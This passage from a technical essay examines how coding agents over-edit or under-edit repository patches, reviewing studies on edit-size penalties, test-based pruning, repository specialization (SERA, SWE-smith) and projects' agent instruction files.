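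A model can easily follow a request to keep the original code when editing a ten-line function, because it can see everything it should preserve. In a repository, an agent can leave nearly all the existing code alone and still write a large patch by adding tests, documentation and new functions. It also has to decide how far the fix should extend. Agents write most of their unneeded code as part of the intended fix, so by their own assessment they may already be changing only what is necessary.

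The way agents work may also make their patches larger. Systems that revised a patch over several rounds averaged 406% more changes than developers, compared with 96% for systems that didn't. Systems that saw selected parts of the code, such as the relevant classes and functions, made 73% more changes than developers, compared with 221% for systems that saw the full repository.

However, the two results on prompting come from different kinds of study. Zhu and colleagues gave the same models the same bugs with and without the sentence, so they could measure its effect. Luo and colleagues compared systems that also differed in their models, tools and procedures. Developers whose agents wrote bloated patches may have been the most likely to add an instruction against them, which would hide any benefit. Goel and colleagues planned to test preservation prompts on repository tasks but did not run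 the experiment.

Prompts can shrink a patch that already exists. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to trim SWE-agent's patches, the average excess fell from 691% to 42%. But the trimmed patches solved 30 fewer tasks, and those from the other three systems solved 29 to 44 fewer.

### Cleaning up a finished patch

Goel and colleagues tested ways of removing unneeded code without training a model. In a self-audit, they gave a model the issue and its own finished patch, and told it to justify each block or drop it. For a few models, a closely related model did the audit instead. In test-based pruning, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the tests still passed. It used the tests an agent would have in practice, namely its own and those already in the repository.

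The table classifies blocks as unneeded by the stricter standard from the probes. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 1.8% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 13.4% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the repository's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 10.9% |

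Pruning found nearly twice as much of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. The last column also understates the risk of pruning. Only 2,495 patches had suitable tests for pruning, and 1,468 of those had a single code block, which the program never removed. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore all have come from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed.

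Pruning makes these mistakes because the available tests run too little of the new code, and deleting a line that no test runs won't make a test fail. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests by agents and found that the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents had changed in Java and only 27.0% in Python.

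The self-audit was better at distinguishing useful code from unrequested changes. Among blocks that the task's tests didn't need, models dropped 40.5% of those that changed behavior the developer had left alone, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behavior. Models apparently recognize some of their own over-editing when asked to look for it, so training might strengthen the habit, although they still missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded code.

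Stopping agents earlier barely reduced the amount of unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues cut off each run once the agent's own tests first passed, 97.3% of the patches still solved the task, but code necessity rose only from 0.700 to 0.710 because agents had already written most of the unneeded code. When agents kept working after that point, they were much more likely to change only tests, documentation or settings than to change the code.

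### What a size penalty would remove

Trainers already use size penalties on repository tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair real GitHub issues, using a second model to score its patches. The scoring model learned from targets that included the term

r = −min(η × |Δ|, rₘₐₓ),

where |Δ| is the size of the edit, η sets the price of each unit of size, and rₘₐₓ caps the penalty. As written, the term doesn't distinguish a line of tests from a line of code. The scoring model also sees only the patch and not the issue, so it can't tell whether the task called for a large change. The trained agent solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, but, as with SWE-RL, this doesn't show whether its patches became smaller.

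Tests make up 60% of all the lines that the agents studied by Goel and colleagues changed on SWE-bench Verified, so a penalty on total lines would fall mainly on tests. Tests would also be the safest lines for a model to cut, because omitting them doesn't affect the result when the benchmark resets the test files, while omitting code may cause the patch to fail. A model trained this way could make its patches considerably smaller on average and still write the same unneeded code.

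Many projects would want those tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories and found that 60.1% of those involving agents changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the rest. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but were merged at similar rates.

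Agents' tests can be good at catching bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. They also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But some of the new tests covered code that nobody had asked for. In patches that contained both tests and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to names found only in the unneeded code. Anyone who later removed that code would have to change the tests too.

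A trainer could penalize only code, exempting tests and documentation. But on SWE-bench Verified, the median model already changed fewer lines of code than the developer, so a general penalty would push many patches further below the developer's size. Size is also a poor guide to which code to cut. Goel and colleagues tried to predict which blocks were outside the functions the developer had touched. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, block size scored 0.478, while undoing the block and rerunning the tests scored 0.718.

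They recommend removing unneeded blocks from successful runs before using them for supervised fine-tuning. This would target over-editing more directly than a length penalty and avoid the need to undo blocks during reinforcement learning. But if the trainer used only the task's tests to decide which blocks to remove, more than a third of the removed code could be like the 1,263 blocks that matched the developer's behavior, and the model would learn to leave out parts of a correct fix. The risk may be greater for new features, because developers' own patches for them contain a lot of code that the tests don't check.

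## When the smallest edit is the wrong one

A size penalty is safe only if the smallest patch that passes the tests is also one the project would want. For planted bugs with one-token fixes, it nearly always is. In a whole repository, the smallest passing patch might be wrong for at least six reasons. The project may require other changes alongside the fix, new code may need a safeguard that the old code already has, or a helper elsewhere may already do the job. The fault may lie outside the function that fails, a rename may break the program unless it covers every use, and some tasks ask for a large change.

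### Changes that belong with the fix

In the Jinja case, the agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option to `groupby`, a filter that groups list items by a shared attribute. The option determines whether values such as "CA" and "ca" belong to the same group, and it had to work in both Jinja's synchronous and asynchronous modes. According to He and colleagues, Jinja's contribution guide calls for tests, updates to the relevant documentation, a note in the code's documentation about what changed in which version, and an entry in `CHANGES.rst`.

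The agent wrote the tests, documentation and version note but did not add an entry to `CHANGES.rst`, and its patch still passed all 171 functional checks. The agent would have had to read the contribution guide to learn that an entry was required, and open the changelog to find the "Unreleased" section where new entries go.

The 171 checks didn't require the new tests, the documentation or the version note either, so the smallest patch that passed them would have broken all four requirements instead of one.

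### A safeguard that new code has to repeat

The Tiktoken case involves surrogates, the paired codes that the UTF-16 text format uses for characters such as emoji. When text contains surrogates, Tiktoken's existing recovery step converts it to UTF-16 and back, which joins each matching pair into the intended character and replaces any unpaired surrogate with a placeholder.

The agent left this step out of its new branch for encoding text in overlapping chunks, so malformed text that Tiktoken could encode whole would cause an error if the user requested chunks. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, evidently because none of them tested chunking on malformed text.

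The agent had kept every line of the old safeguard, in keeping with a preference for small edits, but the new code needed the same protection. The agent could have copied the recovery step into the new branch, adding a few lines. A tidier solution would move the step into a function that both branches call, but that requires editing code that already works.

### Helpers and causes outside the function

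Calling a helper that the project already has often makes a patch shorter. Li and colleagues attribute some of the bloat in agents' patches to rewriting existing helpers, so in those cases making a small edit and following the repository's norm lead to the same patch. They conflict when a quick local check is shorter than using the helper. Suppose a project has a function, `is_blank`, that recognizes empty text, spaces and "N/A". An agent could fix `parse_date` by comparing the text with an empty string, which needs no import and passes the test. But `parse_date` would still fail on "N/A", and if someone later added "unknown" to `is_blank`, `parse_date` would fail on that too.

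*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of redundancy in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. The researchers used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared every new function with those already in the repository. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and an existing one. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The gap may partly reflect how much code each group added, because a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match. Huang and colleagues warn that a developer who fixes a bug in the original function may miss the copy.

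*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found the reverse, with more duplicated lines in human-written files than in AI-generated ones, mainly because of code repeated across files. The two results may be compatible, because people often copy and paste, while Huang and colleagues expect models to write the same logic differently each time, a kind of duplication that text-comparison tools tend to miss.

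A patch can also be too small because it treats a symptom. Suppose `parse_date` receives empty text because the function that reads each row of a spreadsheet drops the last column. Returning `None` stops the error and passes the test, but the program now loses every date in that column without warning. The right patch changes the row reader and perhaps leaves `parse_date` alone. Training a model on single damaged functions doesn't cover this case, because the fault is always in the function the model receives.

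### Renames and migrations

A rename is correct only if it updates every use of the old name. If a function has 50 callers and an agent has an independent 98% chance of updating each one, it will update all 50 only about 36% of the time. A patch that misses three callers is smaller than the complete one, and in Python the missed calls fail only when the program runs them.

Jinja's developers once moved the asynchronous version of the `first` filter into the same file as the synchronous version. Both functions were named `do_first`, so the later definition would have replaced the earlier one. To prevent this, the developers renamed the synchronous version `sync_do_first`.

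A half-finished migration from one data format to another can do more damage than a function call that wasn't updated. If one part of a program starts writing dates with the day first while another still reads the month first, the program will read 3 April as 4 March without raising an error.

Agents still find such changes difficult. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested them on refactoring tasks whose reference patches ranged from 35 to 2,073 changed lines. Agents succeeded less often as the required change grew, except for a small recovery above 571 lines, where many tasks were mechanical renames. Even the best model left some required files unedited on a meaningful share of tasks. In the *CROCODIL* experiments on Rust code, the model that Zhong and colleagues trained to make smaller edits was especially poor at replacing a name throughout a function. A size penalty could therefore make this weakness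 worse.

### Tasks that ask for a large change

Some tasks have no small solution. *SWE-EVO* (2025) tests whether agents can take a project from one release to the next, working from its release notes, which requires coordinated changes across much of the code. A preference for small edits could still discourage needless changes, but a patch far smaller than the developers' would probably be missing features.

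Refactoring leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so the existing tests should pass both before and after it. If those are the only tests, the smallest patch that passes is an empty one.

*CodeTaste* (2026) tested agents on large refactorings that developers had made in popular GitHub repositories. With detailed instructions, the best agents scored up to 70% on its measure of agreement with the developers' changes. When they had to decide what to refactor themselves, they scored below 8%. Agents can carry out many large changes but rarely choose the ones that developers chose, although a different refactoring isn't necessarily bad.

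Older models had trouble even carrying out the refactoring. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026) found that 22 of the 50 studies it reviewed reported difficulties with complex refactoring across several files, partly because the models lost track of the wider codebase.

### What a size penalty does to a complete patch

The following calculation uses the reward based on excess edit distance only to illustrate how badly a size penalty can misjudge such cases. Zhu and colleagues did not propose this use of their reward, which compares the bodies of single functions after removing comments.

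Suppose the parts of a repository that a patch touches contain 600 tokens. The smallest fix replaces 30 of them, so its distance from the original is 30/600, or 0.05. A second patch makes the same fix and adds 350 tokens of tests, documentation and changelog, all of which the project requires. It is 950 tokens long and differs from the original by 380, so its distance is 380/950, or 0.40. Its excess is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and its reward is

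r = 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25.

A patch that fails the tests scores −0.2, so the trainer would teach the model that breaking the program is better than following the project's rules.

One possible remedy is to use the developer's complete patch as the reference. But the formula has no lower limit on excess, so a patch smaller than the reference would earn a bonus.

| Patch | Reward if the reference is the smallest fix | Reward if the reference is the complete patch |
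|---|---:|---:|
| Fix only | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Fix plus everything the project requires | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fix plus 350 tokens of needless checks | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fails a test | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With either reference, the reward is higher for the patch that leaves out the required changes, and a changelog entry counts the same as padding. For a refactoring with a reference distance of 0.40, leaving the code untouched would earn 0.50, while making exactly the developer's changes would earn 0.10. Setting negative excess to zero would remove the bonus, but the incomplete patch would then earn the same reward as the complete one.

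The result also depends on how much unchanged code the trainer counts. If the touched files contained 20,000 tokens instead of 600, the complete patch would exceed the smallest fix by about 0.017 and earn a reward of about 0.08. That is much fairer to the changelog entry, but 350 tokens of needless checks would also go almost unpenalized.

Edit size may be a weak guide to correctness even in ordinary debugging. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that edit size is only weakly correlated with passing the tests, and that training for small edits therefore lowers the pass rate. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite when they added edit size to a reward for correctness, but every bug in their tasks could be fixed with a tiny edit.

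### What many small edits add up to

A patch can solve the current task correctly and still make the next one harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 stretches of development from 68 Python repositories, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. An architect agent looked at the tests that the developers' later version passed and the current version failed, then wrote up to five requirements for a programmer agent to implement. The agents repeated this for up to 20 rounds, with each round building on the code from the one before.

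On the problems the agents solved, all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the developers had. Fifteen of the 20 did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks style and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for code complexity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines went toward better structure.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The programmer's instructions were to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, so short patches may reflect the prompt rather than the models' habits. The developers may also have made improvements that no test required. In a sense, the experiment shows what happens when agents follow a small-edit policy for months of development, but it has no comparison group without the policy.

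Most models also broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. However, the programmer wasn't allowed to run tests, which would make such mistakes more likely whatever the size of its edits. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found that scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when agents had to keep developing the same software. It attributes the fall to long-term maintenance and the spread of errors, not to small edits in particular.

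Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured structural decay more directly. Agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and extended them in stages, 196 in all, without seeing the tests. The researchers gave each function *f* a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which has a mass of 120, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines each, which have a combined mass of 80. Its erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. Adding a feature with four branches and 44 lines to the large function raises erosion to 0.71, while putting the same code in a new function lowers it to about 0.51.

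Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches and never wrote a helper for them. Each addition was local and easy to understand, but together they made the function much harder to change.

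Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. It rose over the history of 53% of those repositories. Some of the difference between the agents and the repositories probably comes from the setup, since the agents had no reviewers and added a whole feature at each stage, while most commits add less.

Prompting three GPT models to avoid wordy and overbuilt code lowered erosion by 34% to 58%. But except with GPT-5.4, the code still got worse at about the same rate. This suggests that general advice can give a program a better start without teaching the agent when to reorganize it. Orlanski and colleagues did not test a model trained to make small edits. Such a model might write less duplicate code, or it might add even more branches to existing functions.

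Agents refactor in practice, but seldom to remove duplication. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects, nearly 90% of them by OpenAI's Codex. In 26.1% of the commits, the agent refactored code and said so. Among those for which the researchers could identify a refactoring motive, removing duplication was the main purpose of only 1.1%. The figure for human developers was 13.7%, but it comes from an earlier study of Microsoft developers, so the comparison is rough. The median change in the number of known design problems was zero, although changes such as extracting a new method shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines.

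In this research, edits confined to the inside of a function made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's, so *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) overstates the findings when it cites them as evidence that agents make only low-level edits. Agents and people differed more in why they refactored.

### Proposing the larger change separately

A defender of small edits can answer that an agent should fix the bug in one patch and propose any larger change in another. Horikawa and colleagues similarly recommend putting cleanup in its own commit or pull request and telling agents to avoid refactoring outside the task. They found that 36.6% of the agents' refactorings were in commits that didn't mention refactoring, so reviewers had to check the reorganization along with a feature or a bug fix.

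This works well for refactoring, because delaying the cleanup doesn't change how the program behaves. A reviewer can also check a patch more easily if it isn't supposed to change the program's behavior. But someone has to notice that the cleanup is needed, and the *CodeTaste* results suggest that agents often won't identify the changes developers would make. It therefore makes sense for developers to choose what to reorganize and for agents to do it.

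The same approach can work for duplicated helpers if somebody merges the copies later. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers reacted no more negatively to agents' pull requests than to people's, despite the redundancy, so that merge may never happen. When a suitable helper already exists, calling it immediately is usually easier than removing a copy later.

When the fault is outside the failing function, whether a small temporary fix is appropriate depends on what it does. A patch that stops a server from crashing can keep it running while developers work on a proper repair. Making `parse_date` return `None` would only hide the problem while the row reader kept dropping dates, and the project might not be able to recover the lost data.

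Required companion changes can't wait for a later patch in the same way. Jinja requires the changelog entry with the code change, so a patch without it is incomplete even if the agent promises to add it later. Tiktoken's safeguard can't wait either, because users could run into the error as soon as the project released the new feature. An agent could add the shared recovery function before the chunking feature, but not after it.

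Developers can divide some renames and migrations into safe steps. They add the new name while keeping the old one, move the callers over in batches, and delete the old name when nothing uses it. Each patch is small and leaves the program working, although the developers edit more in total. They can often add large features in stages too, if each stage works without the next. If the old and new versions can't coexist, as with Jinja's two `do_first` functions in one file, the developer has to make the whole change at once.

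## What carries over to a repository the agent has not seen

Developers usually want a coding agent to work in repositories that were not in its training data, including private ones. The agent might carry over a preference about edit size, knowledge of another project's norms, or skill at finding out what a new project expects. Evidence that it carries over one of these is only weak evidence that it carries over the others. A model could make small edits everywhere without ever opening a contribution guide, and a model that had learned Django's conventions might apply them in a project with different ones.

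### Small edits on unfamiliar bugs

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a preference for small edits carries over to new kinds of bugs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on functions they had damaged in 14 ways, then tested it on the same kinds of damage and on 20 new ones, including swapping `min` with `max`, `any` with `all`, and `break` with `continue`.

They compared four training methods. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the exact repair. In a variant called rejection sampling, the model wrote eight repairs of each function and trained on the three smallest that worked. The other two methods were DPO and reinforcement learning with the reward for small, working repairs. The table's last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability. The untrained model scored 32.6% on it.

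| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results on familiar bugs and by far the worst on new ones. Its low excess covers only the repairs that worked, which were fewer than half. The model's general coding score also fell by nearly half. It seems to have learned how to undo 14 kinds of damage, which is much narrower than a preference for small edits.

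Rejection sampling is also a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the model trained with it had the same pass rate on both kinds of bugs. It differs in that the model wrote the answers it trained on. DPO and reinforcement learning also train a model on its own answers, so a model may generalize better when it learns to choose among its own repairs than when it copies repairs from elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning had about half the excess of DPO on new bugs and was the only method that didn't lower the general coding score. It used 16 attempts per bug while DPO used eight, but with eight it still passed on 76.3% of new bugs, with an excess of 0.030.

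The new bugs in the table were in programs from the same collection as the training data. The version of the experiment with one bug per function tested the models on a different collection, BigCodeBench. Reinforcement learning left the pass rate at about 75%, but the DPO model passed only 64.0% of tasks and the fine-tuned model 39.0%. DPO's good pass rate in the table was therefore less dependable than it looked.

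A harder test used real Java bugs from Defects4J that developers had fixed within a single method. The models had trained only on planted Python bugs.

| Model | Pass rate | Tokens edited | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14 billion parameters, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion parameters, trained | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

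Training cut the average edit by about a third in the smaller model and a seventh in the larger one, so the preference for small edits carried over to another language and to naturally occurring bugs. But these averages cover only the few bugs that each model fixed. Pass rates hardly changed, so a developer who switched to the trained model would not get more working fixes.

None of these tests shows how the preference affects work in a whole repository, because the models received the function that needed fixing. A preference that carries over this easily could also carry over to projects such as Jinja, where a complete patch contains more than is needed to pass the tests.

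### Training an agent on one codebase

*SERA*, the Allen Institute for AI's method for fine-tuning a model on one repository, is meant for organizations with private code that no public model has trained on. Many private projects have poor tests, so the method creates training data without running tests.

The researchers give a teacher, the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, a function chosen at random from the repository and tell it that there is a problem related to that function. The problem is one of 51 general types, ranging from faulty state management to unclear code, and it may not exist. The teacher explores the repository, makes a change of its choosing, and writes a pull request describing it.

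Next, the teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change. If *P₁* is the set of changed lines in the first patch and *P₂* the set in the second, the score is

r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|.

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second includes six of them, *r* is 0.6. For specialization, the researchers kept second attempts that had an *r* of at least 0.5. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen 3-32B, on records of the teacher's work, including its reasoning, searches, commands and patches.

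The score doesn't penalize extra lines, so it doesn't discourage over-editing. A second patch with the same six lines and 100 others would also get 0.6. To limit over-editing in the first attempts, the researchers separately discarded any that changed more than 40 lines.

This method is better suited to teaching a model how a codebase works than what its maintainers require. The student can pick up internal functions, file layout and coding patterns because the teacher reads and reuses them. But no maintainer reviews the teacher's patches, and if the teacher doesn't look up the contribution guide, the student learns from thousands of examples that skip this step. In experiments by He and colleagues, models without added guidance met few contribution norms, so a typical teacher would probably leave out many required changes.

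### What specialization gains

The researchers trained specialists for Django, SymPy (a library for symbolic mathematics) and Sphinx (a documentation tool), each on 8,000 records of the teacher's work. Generating the data and training one specialist cost about $1,300. They tested each specialist on the SWE-bench Verified tasks from its own repository and averaged the results of three evaluation runs.

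The table compares the Django and SymPy specialists with a model trained on both repositories, a general model trained on neither, and the teacher.

| Model | Django tasks solved | SymPy tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist, 8,000 records from that repository | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Shared, 4,000 records from each repository | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| General, 10,000 records from other repositories | 45.6% | 48.9% |
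| Teacher | 51.2% | 48.9% |

Specialization added 6.6 percentage points on Django and 2.2 on SymPy compared with general training. These specialists also did slightly better than their teacher, which the researchers attribute to the student having the repository in its weights while the teacher has to read it as it works. They consider the advantage of specialized over general data well supported, but have low confidence that a student matches its teacher. On Sphinx, the specialist solved 37.1% of tasks and the teacher 43.5%.

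All these results come from models limited to 32,000 tokens of context. With 64,000, the specialists fell behind the teacher in all three repositories, by eight points on SymPy (48.0% versus 56.0%). The researchers think this is because they trained the specialists only on shorter records. That is plausible, but a team whose model handles long contexts well might still gain more from letting it read the code than from retraining a smaller model.

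The test may also favor the specialists. Their training data came from five snapshots of each repository, spread over the years that the test issues cover. The researchers didn't use those issues or their solutions to create the training tasks, but a later snapshot contains the developers' fixes for earlier issues, so a specialist could have trained on some of the repaired code. The three projects are public, and Qwen had probably already been trained on their code. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on a private codebase.

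To avoid this problem, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, planted bugs in a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, collected 700 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested models only on SymPy issues from after that date. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these repairs solved 21.2% of the issues, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 repairs from 100 repositories. The same extra training raised a more capable 32-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%. There were only 22 test issues, so each gain amounts to roughly two issues. Still, the results agree with those of the larger Django test, and they show that what a model learns from an old version of a repository can help with a newer version.

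How well a specialist performs in other repositories is less clear. Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe the loss of general performance as slight. In *SERA*, each single-repository specialist worked only on its own project. The shared model did worse on SymPy than the general one, although half of its training data came from SymPy. This suggests that a company with several codebases can't assume one model will specialize equally well in all of them.

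Both studies measured success with tests. Neither checked whether the specialized models wrote required changelog entries, used the project's helpers or kept to its style, so the claim that specialization teaches a model a project's conventions is plausible but unmeasured.

The 40-line limit in *SERA* is a small test of whether one rule about edit size suits every project. Applying it to the training data raised the share of solved tasks from 49.9% to 52.2% on Django and from 46.7% to 51.1% on SymPy. On Sphinx, the share fell from 32.3% to 30.3%, and with general training data it hardly changed. The Sphinx result could easily be noise, since there were only 44 tasks and the score varied a lot between runs. But the researchers found no filter that reliably helped in all three repositories, and advise teams to work out their own.

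### When the norms change after training

A model's weights stay the same when a project changes its norms. Suppose each norm has a 2% chance of changing in any month. After a year, about 78% of the norms a specialist learned would still be correct (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), so if it had learned 50, about 11 would be out of date. Retraining every month at *SERA*'s price would cost about $15,600 a year for one repository, while a team that keeps its norms in a file only has to edit a line when one changes.

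The 2% figure is invented, but projects do revise their instructions. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the root directories of popular GitHub repositories and found that 81.8% of projects with such files had edited them after creating them. Zarzycki cites an earlier study that found half of AGENTS.md files never changed. An edit may only correct a typo or add a command, so these figures don't measure how often a project's norms change.

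The name of the agent instruction file is a convention that changed quickly. Of the projects that adopted agent instructions between January and August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those that have adopted them since May 2026. An agent that learned in early 2025 to check only CLAUDE.md would miss the instructions in the 2,566 projects in Zarzycki's census that have only AGENTS.md, which is 43% of the projects with either file.

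An agent can keep a habit from training after it stops being useful. *SERA* trained its models in software that has a `submit` tool for handing in a finished patch. In Claude Code, which has no such tool, a model still tried to call it. That mistake is easy to notice because the call fails, but an agent that kept writing changelog entries after a project had started generating them automatically would get no error message.

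A specialist could also read the project's current instructions, but these might conflict with what it learned from thousands of training examples. *SERA* didn't test which the model would follow. The question matters more because *SERA* used snapshots from several years. If Django changed a convention during that period, the training data could contain both the old and new forms.

### How much projects' demands overlap

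If most projects had the same norms, a trainer could teach them once and the agent would rarely need to look anything up. Zarzycki's census gives some idea of how much could be taught this way. It covers 22,854 active repositories in 13 programming languages, each with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). In October 2026, 6,006 of them (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md file, a CLAUDE.md file or both. Zarzycki treated each project's files as one set of instructions, then used language models to split the sets into 341,852 statements and sort the statements by subject.

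Instruction sets from different projects often cover the same broad subjects. 74.4% have at least one rule about code conventions and quality, 72.6% about building and delivering the software, and 67.3% about the agent's workflow and conduct. More specific subjects are less common, and the top three are checking the work before calling it finished (49.7%), writing tests (48.2%) and the instruction files themselves (44.3%).

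Squaring these shares gives the chance that two instruction sets picked at random both have a rule on a subject. That chance is about 55% for code conventions and about 23% for writing tests. The chance that they have the same rule is lower, since one project may require a test for every change while another only forbids trivial tests. Even the most common requirement for commit messages, a standard format called Conventional Commits, appears in only 36.7% of the files that have rules about them.

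Some repositories have rules that directly contradict those of others. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI system and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosing AI use and 1.9% forbid it. An agent that did the same thing in every repository would break the fewest of these rules by leaving the credit out of commit messages and disclosing AI use in pull requests. It would still break the rule in about a third of the projects that have one on AI credit in commit messages, and in a quarter of those that have one on AI disclosure in pull requests.

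Other common demands would make good general habits. Only half of projects tell agents to check their work before calling it finished, but few of the others would object if an agent did. A trainer could therefore teach this kind of habit everywhere and leave the agent to look up whatever projects disagree on. The choice between the two should depend on how much harm the habit would do in a project that wants something else, rather than on how many projects mention the subject.

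The subject figures are rough, so the exact ranking of subjects is doubtful. Zarzycki sorted 60 statements himself before seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on the broad subject area only 43% to 50% of the time. He agreed with them 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. The models agreed closely with one another on subjects, but that may only mean that they read the categories the same way. The conflicting rules on AI credit would remain a problem even if the percentages were somewhat off.

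Some of the overlap also comes from shared tools. About 16% of instruction sets show signs of a command that generates a first draft, and one tool's standard opening line appears in 692 of them. Two projects may have similar files because their developers used the same generator, even if neither group deliberately chose those rules.

Nearly three quarters of the repositories in the census had neither file. These repositories may still have norms in a contribution guide, automated checks or reviewers' requests. An agent in an unfamiliar project therefore can't rely on its software to load the rules, and has to know where else to look.

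### Learning to find a new project's rules

Agents can learn to work in repositories they weren't trained on. In *SERA*, Qwen 3-32B solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 46.6% after training on 16,000 records from 121 other repositories. This gain is much larger than the one specialization added on Django, so most of it wasn't specific to one project. Part of it probably came from learning to use the agent software correctly, which matters a great deal for these models.

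The training seems to have taught procedure more than correct answers. The results barely changed when the researchers varied how closely the teacher's second patch had to match its first, even when they accepted patches with no matching lines. The researchers suggest that a flawed attempt can still teach a model how to interpret a request, find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. Looking for a project's rules is the same kind of procedure, so there is reason to expect that agents could learn it too.

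Training on a wider variety of repositories may help an agent work in one it has not seen. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained models on 700 repairs drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling brought a similar gain. The earlier *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) concluded from 491 training examples that variety wasn't yet limiting its agents and that more examples of any kind would help. Variety seems to matter more for following norms than for fixing bugs, because an agent trained on a few projects with the same rules can do well in training without checking what the rules are.

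All of this evidence is indirect because it concerns the number of tasks solved. A direct test would train an agent to find and follow norms in one group of repositories and measure its compliance in another. *SERA*, *SWE-smith* and the code-search project *CodeScout* didn't run such a test.

An agent with a fixed habit would do well if its habit matched the rule in most test repositories. A better test would pair each project that requires a changelog entry with one that forbids it, and count a success only when the agent gets both right. An agent with a fixed habit would then score zero, while one that read the rules could score 100%.

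Researchers could also test an agent on two copies of a repository that differ only in their contribution guides. One guide would require a changelog entry, and the other would say that a script writes the changelog. Because the code, task and tests would be identical, an agent whose patch changed to match the guide must have read and followed it. Running the same test on a specialist would show whether it could set aside a norm it had learned in training.

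## Which approach produces fewer costly surprises

A costly surprise is an effect of a patch that the person who requested it did not expect and must spend time or money to find or undo. A large refactoring is not a surprise if the user asked for it, and an unexpected comment is not costly if a reviewer can delete it in seconds. GPT-5.5's rewrite of the logging function would be a costly surprise, because someone would have to work out why another program could no longer read the log. The comparison covers only changes to code. It leaves out the harm agents can do by accessing systems without permission, because neither approach is meant to prevent that.

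### How each approach goes wrong

An agent trained to make small edits is most likely to surprise people by leaving something out. It may omit a safeguard that new code needs, or stop an error without fixing its cause. Reviewers can easily miss these mistakes because they mostly read the lines that changed, and nothing in the patch shows where a change is missing.

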